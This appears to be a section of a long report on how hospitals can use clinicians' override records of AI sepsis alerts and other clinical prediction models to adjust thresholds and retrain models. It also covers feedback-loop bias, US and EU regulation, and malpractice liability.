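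The trial's expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated 91.8% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 19.5% of cases, partly followed it in 57.3% and did not follow it in 23.2%. The panel considered their decisions justified in 28.4% of cases.

The panel judged 716 decisions unjustified, but clinicians had rejected the advice outright in only 232 cases. They had therefore followed some or all of the advice in at least 484 of the unjustified decisions. A form without a "modify" option would not show how many of those decisions followed only part of the advice.

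The panel's verdict is also incomplete without the clinicians' reasons. A clinician may have left out a recommended test because the patient couldn't pay for it or the laboratory had run out of supplies, but not recorded the reason. Asking for a reason when a visit was left in red would help Penda tell such cases from oversights. When a clinician followed only part of the advice, it would be more useful to ask which recommendation they left out and why.

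### When physicians stop opening the tool

Some clinicians don't use the AI tool they are given, so there is no override to explain. In *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, Yesil (2026) reports on SHAKED, a decision support system built on several language models. The original study, *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (*Nature Medicine*, August 2026), tested SHAKED in one of two parallel units of a large emergency department.

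The study covered 1,138 patients over four weeks. Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and the researchers found no harm to patients. Patients stayed for an average of 4.9 hours in both units. Use of the tool nevertheless fell from 68% to 30%.

Yesil's headline conflates two trends. The fall from 68% to 30% happened over the four weeks of the study, as the *Nature Medicine* summary also describes. Separately, each additional hour on shift lowered the odds that a physician would open the tool by 28%. At that rate, a physician who opened it for half of patients at the start of a shift would open it for about 21% after four hours and 7% after eight.

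Yesil attributes the decline within shifts to fatigue. That is plausible, but his figures would also fit physicians seeing fewer new patients late in a shift, or having less time because the department had filled up. Physicians were more likely to use the tool for radiology consultations, which suggests they were choosing where it helped. Fatigue within a shift would not by itself explain why use fell from week to week, since physicians start each shift rested. By the fourth week, some may have decided that the tool, though accurate, rarely told them anything new.

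The same pattern could distort an override log. If clinicians late in a shift dismiss alerts faster or pick the first reason on the list, a unit with long shifts could seem to have a worse threshold than a unit with short ones. A hospital can check this by recording how long the clinician has been on shift with each response, then comparing early and late responses to alerts with similar scores. If "no infection suspected" becomes more common as the shift goes on but sepsis does not become rarer among those patients, the hospital should look at workload before it changes the threshold.

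## Using override records to change thresholds and retrain models

If many overrides still point to a fault in the alert after a hospital has allowed for fatigue and workload, the hospital can move the cutoff, recalibrate the scores, add an input or an exclusion, or retrain the model on clinicians' responses. Each option changes more of the system than the one before and is harder to check and undo. *Emerging technologies for early risk stratification and precision management*, a 2026 review about diabetic kidney disease, recommends a similar order, starting with simple corrections to the scores and escalating to partial or full retraining.

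### Four repairs, in rising order of risk

| Repair | Reasons that could support it | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Move the cutoff | "Risk too low to act on", from many clinicians and mostly for scores just above the cutoff | The hospital misses more cases |
| Recalibrate the scores | "Usual for this patient" or "infection unlikely", where fewer patients have the condition than their scores imply | Successful treatment looks like overestimated risk |
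| Add an input or an exclusion | "On warfarin", "Wrong or missing data", "Does not fit the patient's goals" | Patients who lack the new input lose their alerts |
| Retrain on clinicians' responses | Repeated disagreements that outcomes have shown to be right | The model learns clinicians' habits and mistakes |

Moving a cutoff is the easiest change to predict. If the hospital has stored its scores, it can list every alert that a higher cutoff would have removed. It can also restore the old cutoff in minutes.

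The simplest kind of recalibration corrects every score with the same formula. Suppose a model's predicted odds of sepsis are twice the true odds for every patient. Halving the predicted odds corrects this, turning a score of 0.20 into 0.11 and a score of 0.33 into 0.20. The patients stay in the same order, so a hospital that keeps its cutoff at 0.20 loses the same alerts as if it had raised the cutoff to 0.33 without recalibrating. Recalibrating only one group, such as the dialysis patients in the earlier example, does change the order.

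A model's predictions can also become less accurate if it isn't retrained. In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, a 2026 simulation, the average gap between predicted and observed risk was 3.1 percentage points with weekly retraining and 5.2 with none. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, a systematic review, found that models in clinical use often lacked an updating strategy.

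### A new input can hide untested patients

If clinicians keep reporting that a score ignores blood results, developers might add those results to the model. In *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026) simulated this change on 78,475 emergency department visits. The original model predicted hospital admission from vital signs and other information from the first three hours. The update added laboratory results, which 83% of patients had by then. For comparison, the team also retrained the model without adding anything. Each version flagged the 20% of patients with the highest scores.

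| | Retrained on old inputs | With laboratory results | With results and two thresholds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of all admitted patients flagged | 35.9% | 38.4% | 38.1% |
| Share of admitted patients without results flagged | 18.8% | 4.2% | 18.7% |

Clinicians tend to order tests for patients who look ill, so the updated model learned to predict lower risk for untested patients. Untested patients are at lower risk on average, and the model's predictions for them became better calibrated. But those who did need admission now ranked below many tested patients. For each admitted patient without test results whom the updated model stopped flagging, it flagged about three more with results.

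Separate thresholds for tested and untested patients restored nearly all of the lost alerts with almost no downside. At a second hospital, the model's flag rate for admitted patients without test results fell from 22.6% to 4.9%, and two thresholds brought it back to 22.4%. Two thresholds did not fully restore alerts for Black patients without results at the first hospital, of whom the model flagged 14.2% after ordinary retraining and 11.7% with two thresholds.

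Neither an override log nor the usual accuracy measures, which improved, would reveal this fault. A hospital that adds an input has to separately count the patients who have no data for it.

### Learning alert rules from what clinicians reject

Some researchers look for patterns in which alerts clinicians accept and reject, rather than using their stated reasons. Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) did this in *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support*, using 2,991,823 firings of 139 alerts at Vanderbilt in 2019 and 2020. For each firing, they had 2,689 facts that were available to the software before it showed the alert, such as the patient's diagnoses and the clinician's role.

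The team first trained models to predict whether a clinician would accept an alert. It then used explainable machine learning, a set of methods for making a model's behaviour understandable, to turn the patterns into if-then rules. For example, a rule might be that clinicians are unlikely to accept a breast cancer screening alert for a patient in a hospice, and the matching suggestion would be to stop showing that alert for hospice patients. The team then filtered the suggestions, partly by requiring a rejection rate above 98%, which left 1,727.

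Liu and colleagues classed 96 of the suggestions (5.6%) as helpful. Of these, 76 fully or partly matched changes that the hospital had already made, and experts endorsed the other 20 in interviews. The share is low partly because the data were old, and 425 suggestions concerned alerts that Vanderbilt had since retired. The helpful suggestions would have removed 9.3% of all alert firings, but two alerts account for about 92% of that reduction. One prompted staff to confirm that a patient had arrived in a bed, and the other concerned incomplete medication lists.

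Some of the method's suggestions were sensible, such as turning off a warning about certain painkillers in pregnancy on the ward for women who had already given birth. The hospital made that change in August 2020. Other suggestions would have been dangerous. One was to hide an alert about suicidal patients from clinicians who logged in under one psychiatric department, because they rarely accepted it. Experts rejected the idea and thought those clinicians might need training.

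The method found a real pattern in both cases but couldn't distinguish irrelevant alerts from neglected ones. Override reasons, which Liu and colleagues did not use, could help make that distinction. For example, "patient has delivered" would support removing the painkiller alert, but "no time" would not support removing the suicide alert.

The same weakness affects filters that suppress alerts automatically. Liu and colleagues describe an earlier model that could have suppressed 54.1% of medication alerts while losing only 0.9% of those that clinicians accepted. This result is reassuring only if clinicians accept important alerts, and in Cho and colleagues' kidney study they often did not.

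Language models can propose alert exclusions without an override log. In *Using AI-generated suggestions from ChatGPT to optimize clinical decision support*, an early test, experts found the suggestions relevant and easy to understand but rated them low for acceptance. Newer models would probably do better, but identifying which alerts staff neglect would still require local data.

### Treating overrides as training data

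Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, propose a way to retrain a system on overrides without copying clinicians' weaknesses. The paper is theoretical and reports no validation, though they say validation is under way. They work for Altitude, the company whose primary care deployment prompted the theory, so they have a commercial interest in the idea that overrides are valuable data.

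Their main example is a patient with heart failure. The software recommends that a primary care clinician start an SGLT2 inhibitor, a type of drug that lowers the risk of hospitalisation for heart failure by about 26%. The clinician instead refers the patient to a cardiologist, which delays treatment. Singh and colleagues distinguish five possible explanations for an override:

| Type | What lies behind the override | What it should update |
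| --- | --- | --- |
| Context | The clinician knows something that the record lacks, such as that the patient skips doses | The patient information that the system uses |
| Judgement | The clinician has the same information and disagrees | The system's estimate of the recommendation's value |
| Workflow | The clinician agrees but lacks time, staff or tools | Nothing; leave it out of the training data |
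| Protocol | A clinic rule takes precedence | The system's information about local rules |
| Capability | The clinician lacks the skill or confidence to act | The estimate of the clinician's capability, and perhaps the support on offer |

The software has to infer the type of each override because clinicians don't label them this way. It would use what the clinician did instead, the clinician's past overrides, the responses of more capable colleagues, and any recorded reason. For example, "Not comfortable initiating" suggests a capability override. Singh and colleagues treat recorded reasons as direct but noisy labels, and would use them to train the software to sort the remaining overrides.

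None of the five types covers a misplaced threshold. If a physician accepts a sepsis score of 0.25 but considers it too low to act on, the override would count as judgement, because the physician has the same information as the system and disagrees. The system would then change its estimate of the recommendation's value, although moving the cutoff might be enough.

The heart of the proposal is a formula for the chance that a clinician prefers an alternative to the recommendation:

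P(override) = σ(β × [value of alternative − value of recommendation])

The logistic function σ converts any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. β increases with the clinician's capability in that area of medicine, κ, which runs from 0 to 1: β = β₀ + β₁κ, where β₀ and β₁ are positive constants. Suppose referral is worth 2 units more than the drug. A clinician with a β of 1 would refer 88% of the time, and one with a β of 0.3 would refer 65% of the time. The less capable clinician's choices are more random, so each one is weaker evidence about which option is better. During training, the system also multiplies each response's contribution by β, so overrides count for more when they come from clinicians who seem more capable.

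Neither the values nor the capabilities are known at the start, so the system estimates them in turn:

1. Hold the values fixed, and rate each clinician's capability by how well those values predict the clinician's responses.
2. Hold the capabilities fixed, and re-estimate the values, giving more weight to capable clinicians.
3. Repeat until the estimates settle.

The developers then check the result against patients' outcomes in cases held out of training. If the actions the system recommends are associated with worse outcomes, they discard the result and start again with stronger assumptions about which clinicians are capable.

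### Suppression bias among 50 clinicians

Singh and colleagues imagine a platform with 50 clinicians who manage heart failure. Experienced internists override the drug recommendation 15% of the time, mid-career nurse practitioners 55% and early-career nurse practitioners 80%. The overall rate is 55%. The paper doesn't give group sizes, so the ones below are invented to match the overall rate, assuming every clinician receives the same number of recommendations.

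| Group | Clinicians | Override rate | Weight per clinician |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experienced internists | 15 | 15% | 0.95 |
| Mid-career nurse practitioners | 11 | 55% | 0.55 |
| Early-career nurse practitioners | 24 | 80% | 0.30 |
| All, counted equally | 50 | 55% | |
| All, weighted | 50 | 41% | |

A system that counts every response equally would learn that most clinicians prefer referral, and might stop recommending the drug. Singh and colleagues call this suppression bias, in which a correct but difficult recommendation disappears because many clinicians lack the skill to follow it. With the weights, most of the evidence favours the drug and the system keeps recommending it. It would also give the nurse practitioners more help, such as a note that the patient's kidney function and potassium are in the safe range, with a starting dose and a date for the next blood test.

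The same bias can affect cutoffs. Suppose new nurses dismiss most sepsis alerts with scores from 0.20 to 0.30 because early sepsis is hard to recognise, while experienced nurses act on them. A hospital that looked only at the overall override rate might then raise the cutoff, when training the new nurses would be better. It can check for this without the mathematics by comparing override rates and the outcomes after overrides between new and experienced nurses.

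### Problems with weighting by capability

The method judges capability partly by agreement with the system, which makes the argument circular. The weights in the table are a simple imitation of the method's first step. Each is 0.1 plus the share of a clinician's responses that match the system's preference, which is initially for the drug. If the system had initially preferred referral, the weights would be 0.25 for the internists, 0.65 for the mid-career group and 0.90 for the early-career group. The weighted override rate would be 67%, and the system would become more confident that referral is better. The same records can therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on the system's initial preference.

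Singh and colleagues recognise the circularity. Their system would begin with recommendations from clinical guidelines and estimate capability from credentials, experience and specialty until it had more data. They keep the check against outcomes outside the loop for the same reason. These safeguards are reasonable, but they mean that the system would rely heavily on guidelines, credentials and outcomes to determine which recommendation is right.

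The outcome check is hard to interpret because clinicians may refer sicker patients, who would have done worse in any case. Singh and colleagues say developers need methods for estimating cause and effect, such as comparing similar patients who received different treatments, but do not develop any.

The formula also fits the example poorly. If the drug is the better choice, the formula gives every clinician an override probability below 50%, however low their capability. It can produce near-random choices, but not a group that refers 80% of the time. Giving that group less weight reduces the error but doesn't remove it. The model would need another term for how risky or difficult a clinician finds the recommended action.

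Capable clinicians may also share a mistake. If all the senior doctors in a region learned the same outdated practice, giving them more weight would teach the system that practice faster than weighting all clinicians equally. Singh and colleagues call this amplification bias and propose checking for it by comparing the system with guidelines, other sites and outcomes.

A recommendation that the system no longer shows produces no overrides, so the system can't learn that dropping it was wrong. Singh and colleagues describe an organisation that has trained its clinicians to refer too few patients to cardiologists. Clinicians override referral advice, the system stops giving it, and override rates fall. Patients who needed a cardiologist get worse, but the log doesn't link their decline to the missing advice. Singh and colleagues propose periodically testing rarely shown recommendations, auditing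 the system against guidelines, and tracking what it has stopped recommending. They acknowledge that their learning method alone does not prevent this problem or amplification bias.

The method also needs far more data than most hospital alerts supply. Singh and colleagues estimate that a clinician with 200 chronically ill patients would respond to 400 to 600 recommendations a week, but the average San Diego nurse received about 20 sepsis alerts a year. A hospital could not estimate one nurse's capability from 20 responses, though it could compare groups of nurses.

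### When treated patients look like false alarms

Outcomes are the natural way to check whether overrides were right, but alerts change outcomes by prompting treatment. Suppose 200 patients each have a sepsis score of 0.30, and 30% of them would develop sepsis without alerts. Clinicians accept half of the alerts at random and treat those patients, which prevents half of the cases.

| | Accepted and treated | Overridden |
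| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | 100 | 100 |
| Would develop sepsis without treatment | 30 | 30 |
| Develop sepsis | 15 | 30 |
| Look like false alarms | 85 | 70 |

The score was accurate, but the model appears to overestimate risk because only 22.5% of the patients developed sepsis. The 85 apparent false alarms among the accepted alerts include 15 patients who avoided sepsis because clinicians acted on the alert. Clinicians chose at random which alerts to dismiss, but they appear to have dismissed those for sicker patients.

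If clinicians had accepted every alert, 15% of the patients would have developed sepsis. A hospital that recalibrated on those outcomes would lower the score from 0.30 to 0.15, below a cutoff of 0.20. The next 100 such patients would get no alert, and 30 of them would develop sepsis. Recalibrating again would bring the alerts back, and the cycle could repeat.

Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe the same effect for a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in sepsis. They warn that the models with the most successful treatments may look the least accurate after release. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* finds that a fall in a model's ranking accuracy after release may be a sign of benefit.

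Feedback can also make a wrong prediction look right. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital refuses them ECMO, they die, and a model retrained on their records predicts a 0% chance. Better machines might have saved some of them, but no one could learn this from the data.

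Successful treatment makes some correct sepsis alerts look false. Cautious treatment can also make false alerts look correct if the definition of sepsis depends on the tests and antibiotics that clinicians order, as in San Diego. A hospital can't tell from the final diagnoses alone which effect is larger.

### Simulations of retraining after release

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated how a model's false alarms can corrupt the records used to retrain it. They used 31,269 intensive care stays and a model that predicted death. Whenever the model wrongly predicted that a patient would die and the clinician trusted it, the simulation changed the recorded outcome to death, as if the patient had received only palliative care. The researchers then retrained the model on the altered records and reset its cutoff to keep the false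 positive rate at 20%.

The actual false positive rate rose with each update because the altered records made some false alarms look correct. The model's ranking accuracy stayed about the same, so a hospital that monitored only ranking would have missed the problem. Retraining on recent data alone did more damage than retraining on all the data, because the older, unaffected records slowed the drift.

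When simulated clinicians sometimes relied on their own judgement, the false positive rate generally rose more slowly, so overrides can protect future training data as well as patients. Adam and colleagues point out that this simulation was a worst case. Real clinicians would rarely make every false prediction come true.

The most effective remedy they tried was to exclude from the new training data every patient the model had flagged. That rule would suit a sepsis alert poorly, because it discards most of the cases. They also consider letting the model pass patients it is uncertain about to a clinician, much as COMPOSER gives no score for some hours. But a measure of uncertainty shows only where the model might be wrong, and doesn't distinguish likely false alarms from likely missed cases.

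*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023) reports a larger simulation, based on 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston, that varied how often clinicians followed the model and how well their treatments worked. With sensitivity fixed at 90%, a model that predicted death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged, after a single retraining. A new model also did worse if another model had already influenced the patients in its training data. When two models ran together, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

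No method of updating worked well in every case, and the study concludes that hospitals may have to record when clinicians use a model. An override log is a good place to record this. If it contains the alert, the response and the treatment that followed, an analyst can at least identify the patients whose outcomes the model may have changed. In a hospital with several models, the log should cover all of them.

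Retraining can also improve performance. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, describes other simulations in which retrained sepsis models outperformed unchanged ones during disruptions such as the Covid-19 pandemic. Retraining risks harm when it uses outcomes without accounting for how the model affected them.

One solution is a holdout set, a random group of patients for whom clinicians never see the score. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) proposes retraining only on this group, because the model has not affected these patients' outcomes. The group must be large enough to train an accurate model, but enlarging it denies more patients the benefit of the score. The paper acknowledges that the idea seems ethically doubtful, but argues that the alternatives spread the inaccuracy across all patients.

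Patients whose clinicians overrode the alert cannot serve as the holdout set. Clinicians choose to leave these patients untreated, usually because they look less ill, so a model trained on them would underestimate the risk for everyone else.

Where withholding a score is unacceptable, Balcarcel and colleagues suggest models that predict what would happen under a particular treatment. A sepsis model of this kind would estimate the risk with and without early antibiotics. It needs good data on treatment, ideally from randomised trials. Without trial data, its estimates depend on the assumption that the records contain everything that influenced the clinician's choice. The problem already arises in practice. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* notes that family doctors in Scotland could see and act on the health service's previous score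 for emergency admission risk while its replacement was being developed.

### An update procedure

Suppose clinicians at the invented hospital keep choosing "Usual for this patient" and tapping heart rate or white cell count, mostly for patients who have just had surgery. Clinicians in Chicago had a similar complaint about Epic's alert. The team should turn the complaint into a claim that data could refute: fewer than 20% of patients who score 0.20 to 0.30 in their first two days after surgery have sepsis. It should also check that many clinicians, including experienced ones, share the complaint, and decide in advance what result would justify a change.

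Two reviewers then test the claim by reading a random sample of 60 charts from that group, covering both accepted and overridden alerts, without seeing how the clinician responded. They judge whether sepsis was developing when the alert fired and whether treatment may have stopped it, so that treated patients do not automatically count as false alarms. If they find three cases, the true rate is probably below 14%, which supports the claim. If they find eight, the observed rate is only 13%, but the true rate could be about 25%, so the team should review more charts before changing anything.

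If the claim holds up, the team should make the smallest change that addresses it, which here is a higher cutoff for recent surgical patients only. It should choose the new cutoff using data from some months and test it on data from others. In *BRIDGE*, Sunaryono (2026) found that across 12 retrospective clinical tasks, 20% of the updates that looked better on the data used to choose them were no better, or worse, on new data. In five collections of tasks, 38% to 64% of updates that gained half a percentage point or less were such false improvements, compared with at most 4% of those that gained more than two points.

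Sunaryono's remedy is to test each update on data that weren't used to choose it, and to accept the update only if a cautious estimate of the gain exceeds a set minimum. In the clinical tasks, none of the updates accepted this way was a false improvement. A stricter test will also reject some real improvements, but that is acceptable when the current alert works reasonably well.

The new version should next run silently beside the live one. The team can then compare the two on the same patients and check groups that the repair was not supposed to affect. But this comparison is biased in favour of a higher cutoff, because the live alerts still prompt treatment for patients the new version would skip, and that treatment will keep some of them well. Reviewers should again check these patients' charts to see whether treatment stopped sepsis.

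The hospital could first switch on the new cutoff in a few randomly chosen wards and keep the old version running silently there. The software would then record each patient who would have had an alert before the change. Suppose there are 30 of these patients a month and the team expects 5% to have sepsis, or three of the first 60. If that estimate is right, eight or more cases among the first 60 would occur by chance only about once in a hundred times. If there are that many, the hospital should restore the old cutoff while it investigates.

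The hospital should also leave each change in place for a while before making another. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) recommends a warm-up period before the first update, small changes from earlier values, and a limit on how often updates occur. If the cutoff changes every week, few patients will be assessed with each version, and the team will struggle to tell which change caused a rise in missed cases.

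The complaints about surgical patients will disappear from the log once those alerts stop, even if the new cutoff is wrong. The team should therefore keep the original reasons, the chart review, the old cutoff and the date of the change, and repeat the review if surgical practice or the patient mix changes.

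## Who may use the record: regulation, liability and clinicians' accounts

A hospital that records override reasons to fix an alert also has a record of who dismissed the alert and when. If the patient later dies of sepsis, a lawyer, a manager or a licensing board may want that record for a different purpose. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) distinguishes legal liability, professional accountability, institutional governance and regulatory oversight, and an override log could be used for all four. Clinicians worried about who will read their reasons may write less, or give safer and less informative reasons.

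### A US feedback rule that leaves out learned models

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health IT (ONC), part of the US health department, runs a certification programme for health record software. Developers take part voluntarily, but hospitals rely on certified software to participate in some Medicare programmes. One of the certification rules, 45 CFR 170.315(b)(11), covers decision support. According to ONC's *9 Key Functionalities and Requirements of the New (b)(11) DSI Criterion* (2024), certified software must let users give electronic feedback on an alert. The record must include at least the alert, the action taken, any comment, the user, the date and the location.

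The regulation text in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024) applies this feedback duty only to "evidence-based" decision support. A separate "predictive" category covers technology that derives relationships from training data and then produces an output such as a prediction or recommendation. An alert that fires whenever blood pressure drops below 90 would normally be evidence-based. COMPOSER and Epic's sepsis model were trained on data from past patients, so they almost certainly count as predictive and fall outside the duty, though ONC leaves that classification to the developer.

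ONC originally proposed a broader duty. *Decision Support Interventions (DSI) and Predictive Models* (2023), which describes that proposal, presents feedback as a way to improve all decision support. The final version kept the duty only for the kind of alert whose override reasons were already the easiest to interpret.

The rule also covers only what the software can do, and does not require hospitals to study the feedback or clinicians to give a reason. The required fields are not well suited to correcting a threshold, because they identify the clinician but leave out the score, the cutoff, the model version and the patient's outcome. A log with only the required fields would be more useful for finding out who ignores alerts than whether the alerts are any good.

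### What changes on 28 December 2026

ONC published a deregulatory rule known as HTI-5, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), on 28 October 2026. It removes 14 certification criteria and revises seven, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. The rule ends two duties that apply to AI, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). Since January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool has had to give users 31 facts about the tool, including its training data, known limits, performance and how the developer will monitor it. Developers have also had to manage the tool's risks. Both duties remain in force until 28 December 2026.

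The proposed version of HTI-5, in the Federal Register (2025), only renumbered the feedback clause and did not extend it to predictive models. Nonalgorithmic's account of the final rule mentions no change to the clause.

ONC gave several reasons for dropping the 31 facts. Software developers had reported that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use them. ONC also knew of no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had looked at one. It had estimated that more transparency would save up to $3 billion over ten years by steering hospitals towards better sepsis models, but it found no sign of those savings.

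This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the facts had been available for less than a year when ONC proposed removing them, and a hospital that used them to reject a bad model would have had little reason to announce it. A large majority of public comments opposed the removal, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some commenters pointed out that the main readers were the hospital's governance, purchasing and safety teams, who don't work at the bedside.

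Those teams also need the information to interpret overrides. If a vendor reports that 25% of alerts are correct and a hospital finds 10%, the model may fit local patients poorly. Without the vendor's figure, the hospital knows only that clinicians are unhappy. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the 31 facts into the purchase contract and asking for them again with each model update. A hospital that wants to study its threshold should also ask for the score, cutoff and model version behind every alert.

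Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to keep their own record of overridden alerts, reversed outputs and the time each review took. Its example is a Medicare pilot in which AI systems help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and review by clinical staff raised that to 84%, so reviewers reversed more than half of the AI's non-approvals. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained records about the pilot through a public records lawsuit. A private hospital faces different disclosure laws, but it shouldn't assume that only its own analysts will see its figures.

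### Whether a new cutoff needs approval

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some prediction software as a medical device, but many tools inside record systems fall outside its review. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes risk scores in emergency departments as often locally developed and unregulated. A hospital that built such a score can generally change its cutoff without asking the FDA.

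When the FDA reviews a device, it can authorise a predetermined change control plan, which lets the manufacturer make specified changes later without a new application for each one. According to guidance the FDA finalised in December 2024, the plan should describe the planned changes, include a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and assess their benefits and risks.

A threshold change could fit such a plan if the maker described it precisely enough. For example, the plan might allow a cutoff between 0.20 and 0.30 for patients who had surgery in the past two days, as long as sensitivity in that group stayed above 75% on new data. But the maker would have to foresee the need, and override reasons are most valuable when they reveal a problem nobody foresaw. If the plan didn't mention dialysis patients, a separate cutoff for them would probably need a new review. A maker could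 reduce this problem by including a general procedure for setting group-specific cutoffs, with strict limits on how far they can move.

If the maker wants to be able to give up some true alerts in exchange for far fewer false ones, it should also state in its plan how many true alerts can be lost. A 2019 FDA discussion paper describes a hypothetical intensive care monitor whose maker planned to reduce false alarms while maintaining or increasing sensitivity. Retraining the model might achieve that, but raising the cutoff of an unchanged model would lower sensitivity unless none of the patients who lost their alerts had the condition.

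These plans bind makers. A hospital that picks a cutoff from a range the maker provides is using the product as designed and doesn't need its own plan.

### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers logs and overrides more directly. It would probably treat most commercial sepsis models as high-risk, because they are medical devices that an outside body has to assess. Five of its articles matter most here:

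| Article | Duty |
| --- | --- |
| 12 | The system must be able to record events automatically |
| 14 | The people overseeing it must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output |
| 19 | The provider must keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | The deployer, such as a hospital, must monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and give overseers the necessary training, authority and support |
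| 72 | The provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance after release |

None of these articles requires a clinician to explain an override. A hospital could therefore comply by keeping a log that shows when the alert fired but not why anyone rejected it.

Six months is also short for studying a threshold. The two San Diego departments would collect roughly 1,400 alerts in that time, but a small hospital might have only a few dozen near its cutoff. Patients can sue well after six months. A hospital should decide how long to keep the log based on what the analysis needs and the legal risk, with six months as the minimum.

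The Act also allows for planned changes. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider specified in the original assessment don't count as a "substantial modification". A hospital that makes a substantial modification can take on the provider's legal duties. Whether a new cutoff counts as substantial would depend on how far it departs from what the provider assessed, so a hospital should ask before going outside the range the provider supplied.

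As of December 2026, these duties don't yet apply to AI in medical devices. The Act as adopted applies them from 2 August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that to as late as August 2028. The Act puts emergency triage software in a separate category with an earlier date, so a hospital that uses a score to decide which emergency patients to see first may have less time.

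### How jurors judge an override

Clinicians' fear of a lawsuit depends partly on how jurors would judge an override. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested this in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 US adults. Each read one of four stories in which an AI system advised a physician on treatment and the physician's decision harmed the patient. The system recommended either standard or non-standard care, and the physician either accepted or rejected the advice.

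Physicians who accepted the system's advice to give standard care faced a lower risk of liability than those who rejected it. Rejecting non-standard advice and giving standard care instead offered no similar protection. A sepsis alert usually prompts standard care, such as blood cultures and antibiotics, so it is the kind of advice a clinician would find riskiest to reject.

*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein et al., 2025) asked 1,334 US adults to act as jurors. Each read about a radiologist sued for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The role of the AI varied while the radiologist's mistake stayed the same. The table gives the share of participants who sided with the patient.

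| Role of the AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 56% | 65% |
| AI missed it too | 50% | 64% |
| AI found it and the radiologist disagreed | 73% | 79% |
| Same, but jurors learned that half of the AI's positive findings are wrong | 49% | 73% |

Jurors judged the radiologist considerably more harshly for rejecting a correct AI finding than for missing the same abnormality without AI. In the brain bleed case, this difference disappeared when jurors learned how often the AI raised false alarms. In the lung cancer case, the difference shrank, but by so little that it could have been chance.

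Clinicians have a reason to want a good override log, because the hospital's overall figures might protect someone whose own log entry looks bad. In early tests of COMPOSER, for example, about four in five alerts were false. A nurse accused of ignoring an alert could use that figure to show that dismissing one is often reasonable.

These studies can't show how often clinicians would lose a malpractice case, because participants read short descriptions and answered alone, while real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate. Most malpractice claims also never reach a jury. But clinicians decide how to respond to an alert before any claim is made, and the results suggest that their worry about overriding is reasonable. The same worry could lead a nurse to accept an alert she believes is false, and the log would then not show that the threshold is misplaced.

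### When a lawsuit can reach the log

In a US lawsuit, each side can generally demand relevant documents, which would usually include an override entry about the injured patient. If the entry showed that a nurse closed a sepsis alert after two seconds and chose "no infection suspected", the patient's lawyer could present it as evidence of carelessness. If the nurse had instead typed "examined patient, no fever, lactate normal, recheck in 2 hours", the entry would help the defence, provided that the chart showed the recheck.

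The log can also be used as evidence against the hospital. If fifty clinicians have complained that an alert misses or misjudges dialysis patients and nobody has read the complaints, a lawyer could argue that the hospital had been warned. This risk strengthens the advice in AHRQ's 2025 report not to collect reasons without a good use for them.

The federal Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects some of this material. Hospitals can send safety reports to a patient safety organisation, an outside body that collects and analyses them. The Act keeps confidential both the reports a hospital prepares for this purpose and the hospital's own analysis inside the system it uses to manage them. With some exceptions, neither side in a lawsuit or disciplinary proceeding can obtain them. The hospital also may not punish an employee for making such a report in good faith.

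The protection does not cover medical records or other original records of a patient's care. The live override log will usually be one of these, because the record software creates it during treatment. Sending a copy to a patient safety organisation does not make the original confidential. A reviewer's written analysis of 60 charts is much more likely to be protected if the hospital produces it within its safety reporting system. The same is true of a separate comment about a badly set alert that a clinician submits through that system.

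However, a hospital that uses a record to meet a regulator's demands or to manage staff may struggle to argue that the record belongs to the protected system. Some states' medical peer review laws add further protection. A hospital should get legal advice before promising clinicians that their reasons are confidential.

### What clinicians report

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, from early 2026, describes a sepsis alert that nearly led to harm. Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, was helping in an emergency department when an elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure. The system flagged sepsis, and the charge nurse told him to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart noticed a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone and refused, because her kidneys could not clear the extra fluid and it might have ended up in her lungs. A physician who overheard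 the argument ordered a drug to raise her blood pressure instead. The hospital declined to comment.

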